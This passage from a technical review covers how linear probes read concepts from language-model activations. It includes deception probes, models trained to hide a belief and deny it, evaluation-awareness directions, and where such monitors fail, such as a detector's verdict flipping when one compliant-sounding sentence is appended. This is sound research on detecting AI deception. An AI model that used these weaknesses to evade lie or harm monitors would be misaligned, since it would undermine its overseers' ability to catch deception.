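Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and Σ describes how much activations vary within a class. A small λ makes the direction put less weight on dimensions that vary a lot within a class. As λ becomes very large, the direction approaches that of Δμ.

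Sadeghi and Becker then gave each held-out text two scores, w·h at the last token and the highest w·h over all tokens of the answer or review. They chose the best λ separately for each score. The table gives AUROC on texts they had not used to choose λ.

| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum over tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | 0.906 | −0.051 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | 0.865 | −0.092 |
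| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | 0.868 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | 0.940 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | 0.890 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | 0.928 | −0.054 |

The maximum did worse in all six cases, and each difference was statistically significant. For truthfulness in Gemma, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 3.1% to 13.2%. An AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 is still far above chance, so directions from the last token kept most of their ability to rank pairs correctly at other tokens.

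A vector from a stimulus template would probably lose more performance. Here both steps used the same kind of free text, and the maximum could still fall on the last token. With a vector taken from the template's "is", the text lacks both the template's question and the token the vector came from.

The loss has at least two possible causes. The direction may fit the other tokens badly, as in the example with names. The early tokens of an answer may also contain too little information for any direction to work. Because of causal attention, the first words of a false answer cannot reflect an error that comes later, but one of them can still have the maximum score.

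Separating these causes would require computing Δμ and Σ from the activations at all tokens and then taking the maximum. Sadeghi and Becker did not run this test, and they say their result doesn't show that such a direction would do worse. They did try directions from activations averaged over each text. These never beat the last token when combined with the maximum, which suggests that taking the maximum may be part of the problem.

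### Deception probes from instructed pairs

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned the honesty function template into a supervised deception detector, which later work calls the Apollo probe. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the method keeps the paired instructions and identical statements but replaces PCA with a logistic regression trained to predict, from the activations at the reply's tokens, which instruction preceded the reply. To score a new reply, the researcher averages the classifier's output over the reply's tokens.

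The training data leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. For example, the classifier might be trained only on the activations up to "The blue whale is the" in "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Because attention is causal, those activations can't reflect whether the next word is "largest" or "smallest". The classifier therefore has to learn from the effect of the instruction, not from the truth of the statement.

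Every statement occurs with both instructions, so truth alone would not separate the classes. But a complete true statement conflicts with an instruction to be dishonest, and a classifier could learn to detect that conflict. Leaving out the end of the statement removes this cue too.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the rule a little differently. In this version, the last five words of the statement are removed, and the classifier trains only on the last five tokens that remain. A researcher reproducing the probe should check which version the code implements.

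The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on data such as insider trading, where a model conceals what it has done. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The shift in average scores described above affects a detector's threshold more than any other part.

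The same instructions did much worse on a wider range of data. Natarajan and colleagues tested the probe with Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies. The AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. It was highest when a prompt explicitly told the model to lie, the case most similar to the training data. It was lowest on a dataset in which the model has a reason to lie about facts it knows, where honest replies usually scored as more deceptive than lies.

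Classifiers trained on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear direction could therefore separate the replies almost perfectly, but the direction from the instructed pairs was the wrong one. These scores probably overstate how well the activations represent deception, because a classifier trained and tested on the same dataset can also use features specific to that dataset, such as a phrase that occurs only in the prompts that led to lies.

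Changing the instructions closed part of the gap. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and lying under pressure. The pair about lying under pressure raised the lowest AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Using the best pair for each dataset gave an average AUROC of 0.797, but they could identify those pairs only from the results. The single pair that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721.

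They also generated test data for each kind of deception, so they knew in advance which pair should fit. The matching pair beat the default instructions in 12 of 16 cases. This supports choosing the instruction to suit the kind of lie a monitor has to catch.

In one of their examples, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. A customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The probe built from the default wording flags this answer as deceptive, while the probe built from instructions about outright lies classifies it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default direction may partly reflect whether a reply departs from what the role calls for.

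### Asking a follow-up question instead

A monitor can also restore the template by asking a question after the reply. Cooney and colleagues compared this approach with the Apollo probe. Their method adds a question such as "did you lie in the last message?", lets the model answer yes or no, and reads the activation at the answer. To train the classifier, they had the model answer questions about which country a city is in. The model either answered honestly, lied and then confessed, or lied and then denied it. A "No" could therefore follow an honest reply or a lie, so the classifier could not rely on the answer alone.

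The researchers tested both probes on lies that models were prompted to tell, and on versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B that they had trained to hide something. One version treats the user as a woman when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers read the trained models' written reasoning to check that the models held the hidden belief.

The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

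| Probe | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy / AUROC | Trained lies: balanced accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, average over the reply | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| Follow-up question, answer token | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.75 |

For prompted lies, reading the reply worked slightly better than reading the follow-up question. For trained lies, reading the follow-up question gave much higher balanced accuracy but the same AUROC. The two probes ranked lies above honest replies about equally often, so the difference in balanced accuracy came from their thresholds.

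Both thresholds were set so that each probe would flag 1% of ordinary instruction-following replies. If the Apollo probe then flagged only 5% of the lies and left 99% of the honest replies unflagged, its balanced accuracy would be 0.52. Scores averaged over a reply depend on its words and subject, so a threshold set on ordinary replies may not suit denials of secret knowledge. The follow-up question gives every conversation the same ending, so its threshold probably transfers better.

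The follow-up question helped more clearly when the researchers prompted the original models to keep the secret about gender, without training them. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was near chance, and its AUROC was well below what it reached on the other prompted lies. The Apollo probe therefore performed badly on this kind of lie even before training, while the follow-up probe lost accuracy only when the models had been trained to lie.

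The follow-up probe and the Apollo probe differ in training data as well as token position. The follow-up probe was trained on lies the model generated, and the Apollo probe on statements the researchers supplied as the model's words. Training a follow-up probe on supplied statements would show how much of its advantage comes from the follow-up question.

### How much the direction depends on the wording

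A template-derived direction can work on free text only to the extent that it captures the concept rather than the wording of the template. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. He wrote six passages that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired every test passage with every ordinary one, making 36 pairs. Each passage introduced the same tasks. For each pair, he subtracted the average activation with the ordinary passage from the average with the test passage.

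Two directions computed from the same pair of passages but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. These activations were averaged over the prompt, which could let the passages dominate because of their length. Averaging does not explain the result, however, because the similarity between pairs was still only 0.35 at the last token alone.

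Adding examples does not help, since the direction from a single task already had a similarity of 0.99 to the direction from the full set. The choice of passages could reverse a conclusion about the models. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the detection score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of passages.

Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to what all pairs share, 39.9% to the test passage and 31.5% to the ordinary passage. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 between directions with neither passage in common, and about 0.6 to 0.7 between directions that share one passage. The average over all combinations of the 36 pairs is then 0.37, which matches the value he measured. The 0.27 figure is more relevant when comparing two studies that each write their own prompts.

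Other work has found closer agreement. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors from prompts with different kinds of hint about the answer. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, and the fourth was unrelated to them. Vectors for the same hint on different datasets had similarities of 0.72 to 0.91, except for one from a very early layer. According to the same paper, two random directions in such spaces have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.37 is substantial agreement by comparison.

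Natarajan and colleagues found that scores from their probes for six kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 despite different instructions. The average correlations in two other groups of probes were only 0.53 and 0.59.

A correlation between scores is a different measure from a cosine between directions, and the two can diverge widely. Take v = (1, 0) and w = (0.37, 0.93), which have a cosine of 0.37. If activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, independently, then

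correlation = (0.37 × 100) / √(100 × (0.37² × 100 + 0.93² × 1)) ≈ 0.97.

The scores agree almost perfectly because nearly all the variation in these texts lies along the axis that both directions share. On texts that vary mostly along the second axis, the same two directions would give quite different scores. For a monitor, the correlation between scores on the kind of text it will process is therefore more informative than the cosine between the directions.

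Finding that two directions work well on the same datasets is even weaker evidence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors from different types of prompt. Their effectiveness often correlated above 0.8 across datasets, but the correlations across individual examples varied widely, and some were negative.

Noël's result also applies more directly to function templates than to concept templates. His two passages differ in many ways besides the idea of a test. For example, one describes an oversight team that watches transcripts, and the other describes an agent halfway through a job for a user. The difference between the averages includes all of these differences. The instructions "honest person" and "dishonest person" are much more alike, but any other differences between them also become part of the direction.

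A concept template uses the same question for every stimulus, so the question's own contribution cancels out. Its wording can affect the reading vector only by changing how the model processes the stimulus. Two concept templates for the same quality may therefore produce reading vectors that agree better than those from Noël's passages, though none of these studies compares them.

His choice of concept may also make the disagreement look larger. A direction from randomly relabelled data reached 70% to 116% of the scores published in an earlier study of evaluation awareness. If models represent this concept only weakly, the wording can dominate more easily than it would for sentiment or truthfulness.

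A follow-up question resembles a concept template because it comes at the end of every conversation, honest or not. Cooney and colleagues tried other phrasings of their follow-up question and found that "did you lie?" detected lies best. This comparison did not measure how similar the phrasings' directions are.

Averaging unit-length directions from several templates can reduce the influence of the templates' wording before a researcher uses the direction on free text. If 27% of the variance is common to all the templates and the rest is unrelated between them, a direction from one template has a cosine of about 0.52 with the common part, and the average of ten has a cosine of about 0.89. The common part may include more than the concept, such as a formal tone that all the templates share, so the average also needs testing on text without a template.

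## Reading text that has no template: last token, average or maximum

A researcher can find the direction in free text instead of moving it there from a template. But free text has no fixed word, such as "is", to read. One text may have 15 tokens and another 500, and the last token may be a full stop, a name or part of a word.

When a text has no template, a pooling rule replaces the template token. It reduces the activations of many tokens to one vector, or their scores to one number. Researchers should normally use the same rule to find the direction and to score new texts, because directions found at the last token lost accuracy when Sadeghi and Becker scored each text by its highest-scoring token.

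### The main pooling rules

For a direction v and a text of n tokens with activations h₁ to hₙ, the score is one of the following.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Last token | v·hₙ |
| Mean | (v·h₁ + … + v·hₙ) / n |
| Maximum | the largest of v·h₁, …, v·hₙ |
| Attention-weighted | w₁(v·h₁) + … + wₙ(v·hₙ), where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1 |

With the mean and the weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the researcher combines the activations or the scores.

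Researchers use the term "max pooling" for two methods that can give different scores. Some score each token and take the highest score, as in the table. Others take the largest value in each dimension of the activations and score the resulting vector, which may not match any token's activations. Suppose v = (1, −1) and a text has two tokens, with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). The tokens score 3 and −3, so the first method gives 3. The second method produces the vector (3, 3), which scores 0.

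The weights w can come from the model's attention, so that a token counts for more if other tokens attend to it more. In a decoder this tends to favour early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. A researcher can also train a vector q and make each weight proportional to exp(q·hᵢ). If q is zero, all weights are equal and the result is the mean. If q is a large multiple of v, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, and the result is close to the maximum. Training q sets the weighting between these extremes based on the data, but it requires more labelled examples.

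### How the number of concept-bearing tokens matters

Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose scores vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept raises the score of a single token by 2. The mean rises by only 0.02, which is hard to detect because the mean varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.1 even without the concept.

The maximum does little better, because the largest of 100 such noise values averages about 2.5, while the token that carries the concept averages 2. Reading that token alone would give an AUROC of 0.92, but the researcher doesn't know which token it is.

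The next table gives the AUROC of each rule under the same assumptions.

| Tokens in the text | Effect of the concept | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | raises one token by 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 100 | raises one token by 4 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 100 | raises every token by 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 10 | raises one token by 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Taking the maximum works when at least one token's score is clearly above the noise, while averaging works better when many tokens each carry a little of the signal. If only one token carries it, both rules get worse as the text gets longer. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so real scores are not independent and the figures only illustrate the pattern.

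The table omits the last token because its accuracy depends on how much information about the concept has reached it through attention. The last token can beat both the average and the maximum if all of that information has reached it, but its AUROC is 0.5 if none has. When the text doesn't end with a question, gathering the information there is useful to the model only if it helps predict what comes next.

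### Comparisons with different winners

Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, including academic tone, toxicity and hedging. Three other studies tested fewer rules as part of a larger project:

- Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested detectors that judge whether a described case breaks a regulation.
- Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, classified sentences from company reports and news by whether they concern environmental, social or governance (ESG) matters.
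- Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, looked for concepts that may occupy only part of an image or text.

| Study | Texts | Measure | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | mostly passages of 300–500 tokens | AUROC | 0.764 | 0.770 | 0.748 |
| Sadhu and colleagues | a rule followed by a case | AUROC | 0.952 | 0.853 | 0.885 |
| Hazenoot and colleagues | sentences on social matters, inside a question (Qwen3-8B) | accuracy | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.922 |
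| Goldberg and colleagues | essays from the PERSUADE dataset | F1 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The rows use different tasks and measures, so figures are comparable only within a row. F1 combines the share of positive texts that a detector flags with the share of flagged texts that are positive. Agarwal and Hazenoot and colleagues take the maximum in each dimension, while Goldberg and colleagues take the highest token score.

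### Style that runs through a long passage

Agarwal ran Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, all without chat training, on 37,693 passages. Most concepts had 700 positive and 700 negative training passages. (The paper describes the scores once as coming from a logistic classifier and once from a difference in means. The average over all the rules matches its figure for difference in means.)

The best rule divides a passage into four equal parts, averages each part and then averages the four results. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.7799, against 0.7640 for the last token and 0.7700 for the plain mean. The gap between this rule and the plain mean is surprising, because the two are identical when the parts have exactly the same length. In a passage of 300 to 500 tokens, the last part is at most three tokens shorter than the others, which barely changes the weights.

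The published formula therefore doesn't explain the winning rule's lead over the mean, and the program may compute something different. Two other rules also suggest a mismatch, since both have the formula "first token" but scored 0.5018 and 0.6633. With causal attention, we would expect the first token to score 0.5. The plain mean is a safer guide to what averaging can achieve, and it beat the last token by only 0.006.

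This small difference varied by model. The mean did better with Gemma (0.775 against 0.764) and Mistral (0.768 against 0.751), but the last token did better with Llama (0.777 against 0.767). The mean was more consistent across concepts, with an average rank of 7.0 among the 19 rules, compared with 13.1 for the last token.

The choice mattered most for concepts of medium difficulty, such as toxicity, frustration and the sentiment of film reviews. On six of these, the winning rule scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token for every concept and model. Those six leads add at least 0.015 to the average lead over all 17 concepts, which was 0.016, so the last token must have been about as good or better on the other 11 taken together.

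Some of those 11 concepts were too easy to show differences between the pooling rules, and five were too hard. Four of those five, including hedging and causation, had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.41. A lack of information in the activations, which is Agarwal's explanation, would give an AUROC of 0.5. The negative passages for these concepts are copies of the positive ones with the marker words removed or replaced. If one version was in the training data and the other in the test data, the direction would tend to give the test version the label of the training version, which is wrong. That would push the AUROC below 0.5 under any pooling rule.

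A token chosen at random did as well as the last token, scoring 0.7649. Academic or bureaucratic style shows throughout a passage, so any token can reflect it. Weighting tokens by the model's attention gave 0.7702, almost the same as weighting them equally. Averaging only the last 4 or 8 tokens did slightly worse than reading the last one alone.

Averaging also suits measuring how much of a text concerns a concept, rather than whether the concept appears at all. Hazenoot and colleagues built paragraphs of ten sentences and varied how many concerned the topic, from none to all ten. They placed each paragraph inside a question and scored it with classifiers trained on single sentences. With the mean, the rank correlation between the score and the number of relevant sentences was 0.82 to 0.93, depending on the model and topic. With the rule that had worked best for single sentences, usually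 the last token or the maximum, it was 0.61 to 0.89. One strongly relevant sentence can produce a high maximum, so further ones add little to it.

### Concepts confined to a few words

The mean works less well when a text expresses the concept only briefly. Goldberg and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and found that the maximum beat the mean on all three of their main text datasets: PERSUADE, GoEmotions, which covers emotions such as joy (0.45 against 0.28), and El Capitan (0.70 against 0.52). The last token did no better than a random one, with F1 differences of at most 0.02. Asking the model directly whether the concept was present also scored well below the maximum.

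Many tokens in passages that express joy scored no higher than tokens in texts without joy. For most concepts, detection was best when only the highest 5 to 10% of scores from tokens labelled with the concept exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold caught more of those tokens but also too many from other texts.

Goldberg and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of an attention head that both looks for the concept direction and writes along it. The score of token i changes from one layer to the next according to

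sᵢ(new) = sᵢ + λ(αᵢ₁s₁ + … + αᵢₙsₙ),

where λ is the strength of the head, and the attention weight αᵢⱼ grows with the product of sᵢ and sⱼ. High-scoring tokens therefore attend mainly to other high-scoring tokens and gain more from the update. They proved that differences between scores grow in this model, and grow fastest among the highest scores when a few tokens stand out above the rest. After many layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences among high scores shrink again. In real models, switching off heads of this kind reduced the gap between the top scores and the rest by more than switching off random heads.

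How well the maximum works depends as much on the size of the noise as on the size of the peak. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are zero at most tokens, so the maximum picks up little noise. This may be why Tillman and Mossing found that the maximum helped with such features but not with ordinary activations.

In short texts, the rules differ less. On Hazenoot and colleagues' single sentences about social matters, the maximum beat the last token with all four models, but only by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. They report that the last token was best for environmental matters, based on 95.1% against 95.0% for the maximum with Qwen3-8B. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the maximum was ahead by 0.2 points. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about one point, so the environmental results don't favour either rule. For governance, the maximum gave the highest figure, 86.4% with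 Llama-3.1-8B, but the last token reached 86.0% with the same model.

### Texts that end on the part to be judged

The last token was clearly best only in the compliance study. Sadhu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and texts from 20 regulatory domains. Each text gave a rule and then a case, and the researchers removed the sentence that stated the legal outcome. They found a direction by subtracting the average activation for violations from the average for compliant cases.

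| Tokens read | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the response only | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

The layout of the texts explains much of this. The rule comes before the case, so the activations at its tokens cannot reflect what happened in the case. The rule also contains little information about the label. Deleting it left the last-token AUROC at 0.955, while giving the model only the rule produced 0.563. Averaging over all tokens therefore includes many activations with almost no useful information, and excluding them recovers most of the loss.

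A count of the words in each text, with no language model, scored 0.896 on the same task. This is higher than the scores from taking the maximum or the mean over all tokens, so a poor pooling rule can cancel the benefit of using activations.

When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order so that the text ended on the rule, the last token lost its advantage and its AUROC fell to 0.668. That is below the 0.714 that random directions averaged in the original order after using labels to choose the best layer. The last token could still attend to the whole case after the reversal, but the model evidently did not gather the relevant information there.

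Without a closing question, the last token mainly reflects the text just before it. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case changed the verdict on 72.4% of the violations the detector had caught, compared with 3.4% for the word-count method. Adding a sentence with the opposite verdict at the beginning changed almost nothing. This is a serious weakness for a monitor that reads replies, because a reply may end with a polite offer of further help, whatever came before. The maximum or the mean can still pick up a harmful passage in the middle.

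Cutting off long texts causes a similar problem. Sadhu and colleagues limited inputs to 512 tokens, which was enough for all of their main data. On another benchmark with longer cases, the last token within the limit was often in the middle of the case, and the AUROC was 0.46.

Hazenoot and colleagues show how much adding a question helps at the last token. For governance, they tested 500 sentences, both bare and in six versions that added a question.

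| Model | Last token, bare sentence | Last token, best question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 83.0% | 87.8% |

With the mean, accuracy varied by only 0.6 to 2.4 points across the same seven versions. For Gemma, it was at least 85.4% in every version, including the bare sentence, where the last token reached 83.0%. That difference is within the margin of error but, like the order reversal, it suggests that the last token depends more on a suitable ending than the mean does.

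### Linear artificial tomography without a template

Free text also makes it harder to find a direction without labels. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
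| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Supervised linear classifier | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| LAT | 0.712 |
| PCA on the positive texts | 0.652 |

The version of LAT in this benchmark uses no template and does not read a fixed position, so its result is not strong evidence against LAT with a template. It collects the activations of all tokens in all training texts and pairs them at random. One pair might contain "bridge" from one text and "the" from another, so the difference between their activations mainly reflects the two words. With a template, both activations come from the same word, so its contribution cancels out.

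Wu and colleagues also tried LAT on tokens from the positive texts alone, so no pair contrasted a text that has the concept with one that lacks it. They found no significant difference in performance. The score of 0.712 is therefore weak evidence of how well LAT works at a template token. Difference in means works better with arbitrary tokens because it uses the labels and averages thousands of activations in each class, which cancels most of the effect of individual words.

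Even with one vector per text, the result depends on how the concept direction is computed. In Agarwal's tests without a template, a PCA construction based on Zou and colleagues' method scored 0.591 averaged over all pooling rules, compared with 0.737 for difference in means. This gap is about nine times as large as the one between the best pooling rule and the last token. Without a template, PCA may pick up differences in topic, length or wording instead of the concept.

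The highest scores in the Wu and colleagues table also call for some caution. GPT-4o mini generated the positive texts, while the Gemma model under study generated the ordinary negative ones, so a detector could partly rely on differences in style between the two models. The test set also includes harder negatives from GPT-4o mini, which use a related word in a different sense, but a detector based on word counts still scored 0.914.

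The paper's formula for detection takes the highest token score in each text, but its results section describes the score as the mean over tokens. The ranking of methods therefore can't count as evidence for either pooling rule, and anyone reproducing the ranking would need to check which rule the code uses.

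## Selecting and validating a position

The best token varies with the model, the concept and the kind of text, so a researcher has to choose one for each new monitor using labelled examples. The two main risks are that the program reads a different token from the intended one and that a token scores best on a small sample by luck.

### Deciding what the monitor will read

The text a monitor receives in use determines the candidate positions. A monitor that can run the model a second time can wrap each text in a template and read at the closing "honesty", the word "is" or the assistant marker. A monitor that scores a reply while the model is writing it can use only the markers before the reply and the tokens written so far. For a finished passage without a template, the candidates are the last token and the pooling rules. The labelled examples should match the text in use in form, length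 and chat format.

The best choice also depends on the number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared supervised classifiers of truth on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The last token worked best with 100 labels, but with 10,000 labels, learned weights over the last few positions lowered the error by 0.025 to 0.046. A rule that works best with thousands of labels may therefore be a poor choice for a monitor trained on only a hundred.

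### Locating tokens by their content

The next step is to print the tokens of several complete prompts with their indices. A fixed negative index depends on everything that follows the token, including markers that the software adds.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an error of this kind. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a question followed by a short-term or long-term choice, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of choice apart. They first read position −1, which was the line break after "assistant". They then searched for the marker that ends the user's turn and read the token just before it, which was the last token of the choice. Accuracy at the best layer rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the distance between the two class averages rose from 2.62 to 30.30.

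The vector from the unintended token still classified 93% of the choices correctly, so accuracy alone did not reveal the error. Noise could not have reached that accuracy, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the earlier vector essentially noise. The line break can even be the better token for monitoring what the model is about to prefer. When the model itself had to choose between two options, its preference became cleanly separable only over the course of the turn markers. The end of the choice is better suited to monitoring what a text proposes.

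It is safer to define each position by its content and compute its index for each prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines positions such as the last token of the user's turn, the last token of the assistant header and the halfway point of the model's reasoning. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removes the end marker and any final full stop from each answer, so that the last token is always part of the answer.

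The program can find a word using the range of characters that each token covers. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) locates words this way but keeps only the first match in each text. In a LAT template, the first match is the uninformative opening mention, so the search has to return the last match. The program should also stop if the token it finds is not the one the researcher expected.

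### Tokenization and padding errors

Most of these errors produce plausible numbers and no error message.

| Error | What happens to the position | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Changed chat format | −1 moves to a different marker | the average score shifts for every text |
| Trailing space in the template | −1 may be a space instead of "is" | all texts share a last token, but it is the wrong one |
| Right padding | −1 is padding in all but the longest text | a text's score changes with the other texts in its batch |
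| Left padding | positions counted from the start move | the same, or scores that vary with text length |
| Truncation | the end of the template disappears | accuracy drops only on long texts |
| Concept word with different tokens | the index lands on another piece, or a search finds nothing | missing matches, or scores that depend on spacing |

Chat formats can change without any edit to the stimulus template. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that when a program formats a chat as plain text and then tokenizes it with the default settings, some tokenizers add start and end tokens that the text already contains. An extra end token shifts every negative index by one. The `add_generation_prompt` setting controls whether the prompt includes the markers that open the assistant's turn.

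An added start token shifts every position counted from the beginning by one. According to *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, a page from the TransformerLens interpretability library, off-by-one errors usually come from this token. Tokenizing parts of a prompt separately may also produce different tokens than tokenizing it whole, according to the same page, so it is safer to tokenize the complete wrapped text at once.

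Spaces cause similar trouble. *I blame the tokenizer* (2024) documents that Llama 2's tokenizer silently puts a space before any text. The space usually merges with the first word, as in "hello", but becomes a separate token before some characters, including an Earth emoji. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that in Qwen3-8B, "leaf" has different token IDs with and without a preceding space. A search for a concept word by token ID can therefore find the word in the middle of a sentence but miss it after a quotation mark.

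Padding adds dummy tokens to make the texts in a batch the same length. The tokenizer's attention mask marks each real token with a one and each dummy with a zero. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reads the last position marked one, which is the last real token whether the padding is on the left or the right.

The activation can still be wrong when the token index is correct. In the forum post *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi describes adding four padding tokens before a sentence for GPT-2 and masking them properly. The model then continued the sentence by repeating "hello". The padding had shifted the position numbers of the real words, which GPT-2 uses to represent word order.

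Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, tested the effect of leaving out the attention mask by putting up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before prompts for ten chat models. Activations changed most in Llama 2 7B and 13B and two small Qwen models, and much less in the Gemma models. The refusal direction computed from the padded prompts changed in much the same way. Every prompt in a comparison had the same amount of padding, but in an ordinary batch shorter texts get more, so without the mask a reading vector could partly capture text length.

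A simple test is to process a few texts alone, process them again in a batch with longer texts, and compare the activations, which should match apart from rounding. The test should include several padding lengths, because an error can appear at one length and not another. *Bug Report* describes an image-and-text model whose output changed substantially with seven padding tokens but not with eight, although the masks and position numbers were correct. Prompts without an image were unaffected.

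Truncation is most harmful when it removes the closing question, because the program then reads a token in the middle of the stimulus. Shortening the stimulus before inserting it into the template avoids this. When a word falls outside the limit, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* recommends dropping the example instead of reading a nearby token.

### Searching positions and layers together

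The researcher can compare candidate positions on validation data kept separate from the training examples and the final test set. Both members of a matched pair, and every rewording of the same situation, belong in the same set. Otherwise a classifier can score well by matching wording from its training examples.

Position and layer need to be searched together because the best layer can differ between tokens. For example, the concept word worked well on the Utility pairs in the middle layers but not in the later ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used a two-stage search, which needs less compute. It picked five layers using activations averaged over tokens, then compared the average, the last token and all tokens at only those layers. The first stage could exclude a layer that works well only at the last token.

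The joint search may also show that the choice of position hardly matters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) selected the end-of-turn marker for Gemma-3-27B and the last prompt token for Qwen-3.5-122B. It describes this choice as a small optimization, because classifiers in the middle-to-late layers had nearly the same direction at every position.

Small validation sets cannot settle such choices. For n pairs and a true accuracy p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

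√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/25) = 0.08

for 25 pairs and an accuracy of 80%. The measured value will often be 8 points too high or too low. Each pair counts for 4 points, so a three-point gap between two positions could not even appear in a single run.

Testing both positions on the same validation pairs makes the comparison more precise, because only pairs where their results differ affect the difference in accuracy. If the results differ on a share d of the n pairs and the positions are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(d/n). With d = 0.2 and 25 pairs, this is 9 points. Reducing it to 1.5 points, half of a three-point gap, takes about 890 pairs, or about 440 if d = 0.1. Repeating LAT with new training pairs is no substitute for more validation pairs, because every run uses the same validation pairs.

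### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a researcher tests 5 positions at 32 layers, and all 160 combinations have a true accuracy of 80%. Some will score higher by luck, and the researcher will pick one of those. If X is the number of errors one combination makes on n pairs, and the K combinations make their errors independently, the expected number of errors for the best one is

P(X > 0)ᴷ + P(X > 1)ᴷ + … + P(X > n − 1)ᴷ.

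The table gives the expected accuracy of the winner on the validation data.

| Combinations | 25 pairs | 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 89% | 82% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% |
| 32 | 95% | 84% |
| 160 | 98% | 85% |

With 25 pairs, the best of 160 combinations could score 98% even if every combination had a true accuracy of only 80%.

Real combinations are not independent, since neighbouring layers have similar activations and tend to make the same errors. If all 32 layers at a position made exactly the same errors, there would be only five distinct candidates, and the expected best score would be 89% instead of 98%. Luck that affects all candidates equally gives none of them an advantage.

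For larger validation sets, a normal approximation covers the cases in between. If any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is about

standard error × √(1 − ρ) × c,

where c is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal values, about 2.7 for 160. With 500 pairs, the standard error is 1.8 points. The inflation is then 4.8 points without correlation and 1.5 points with ρ = 0.9.

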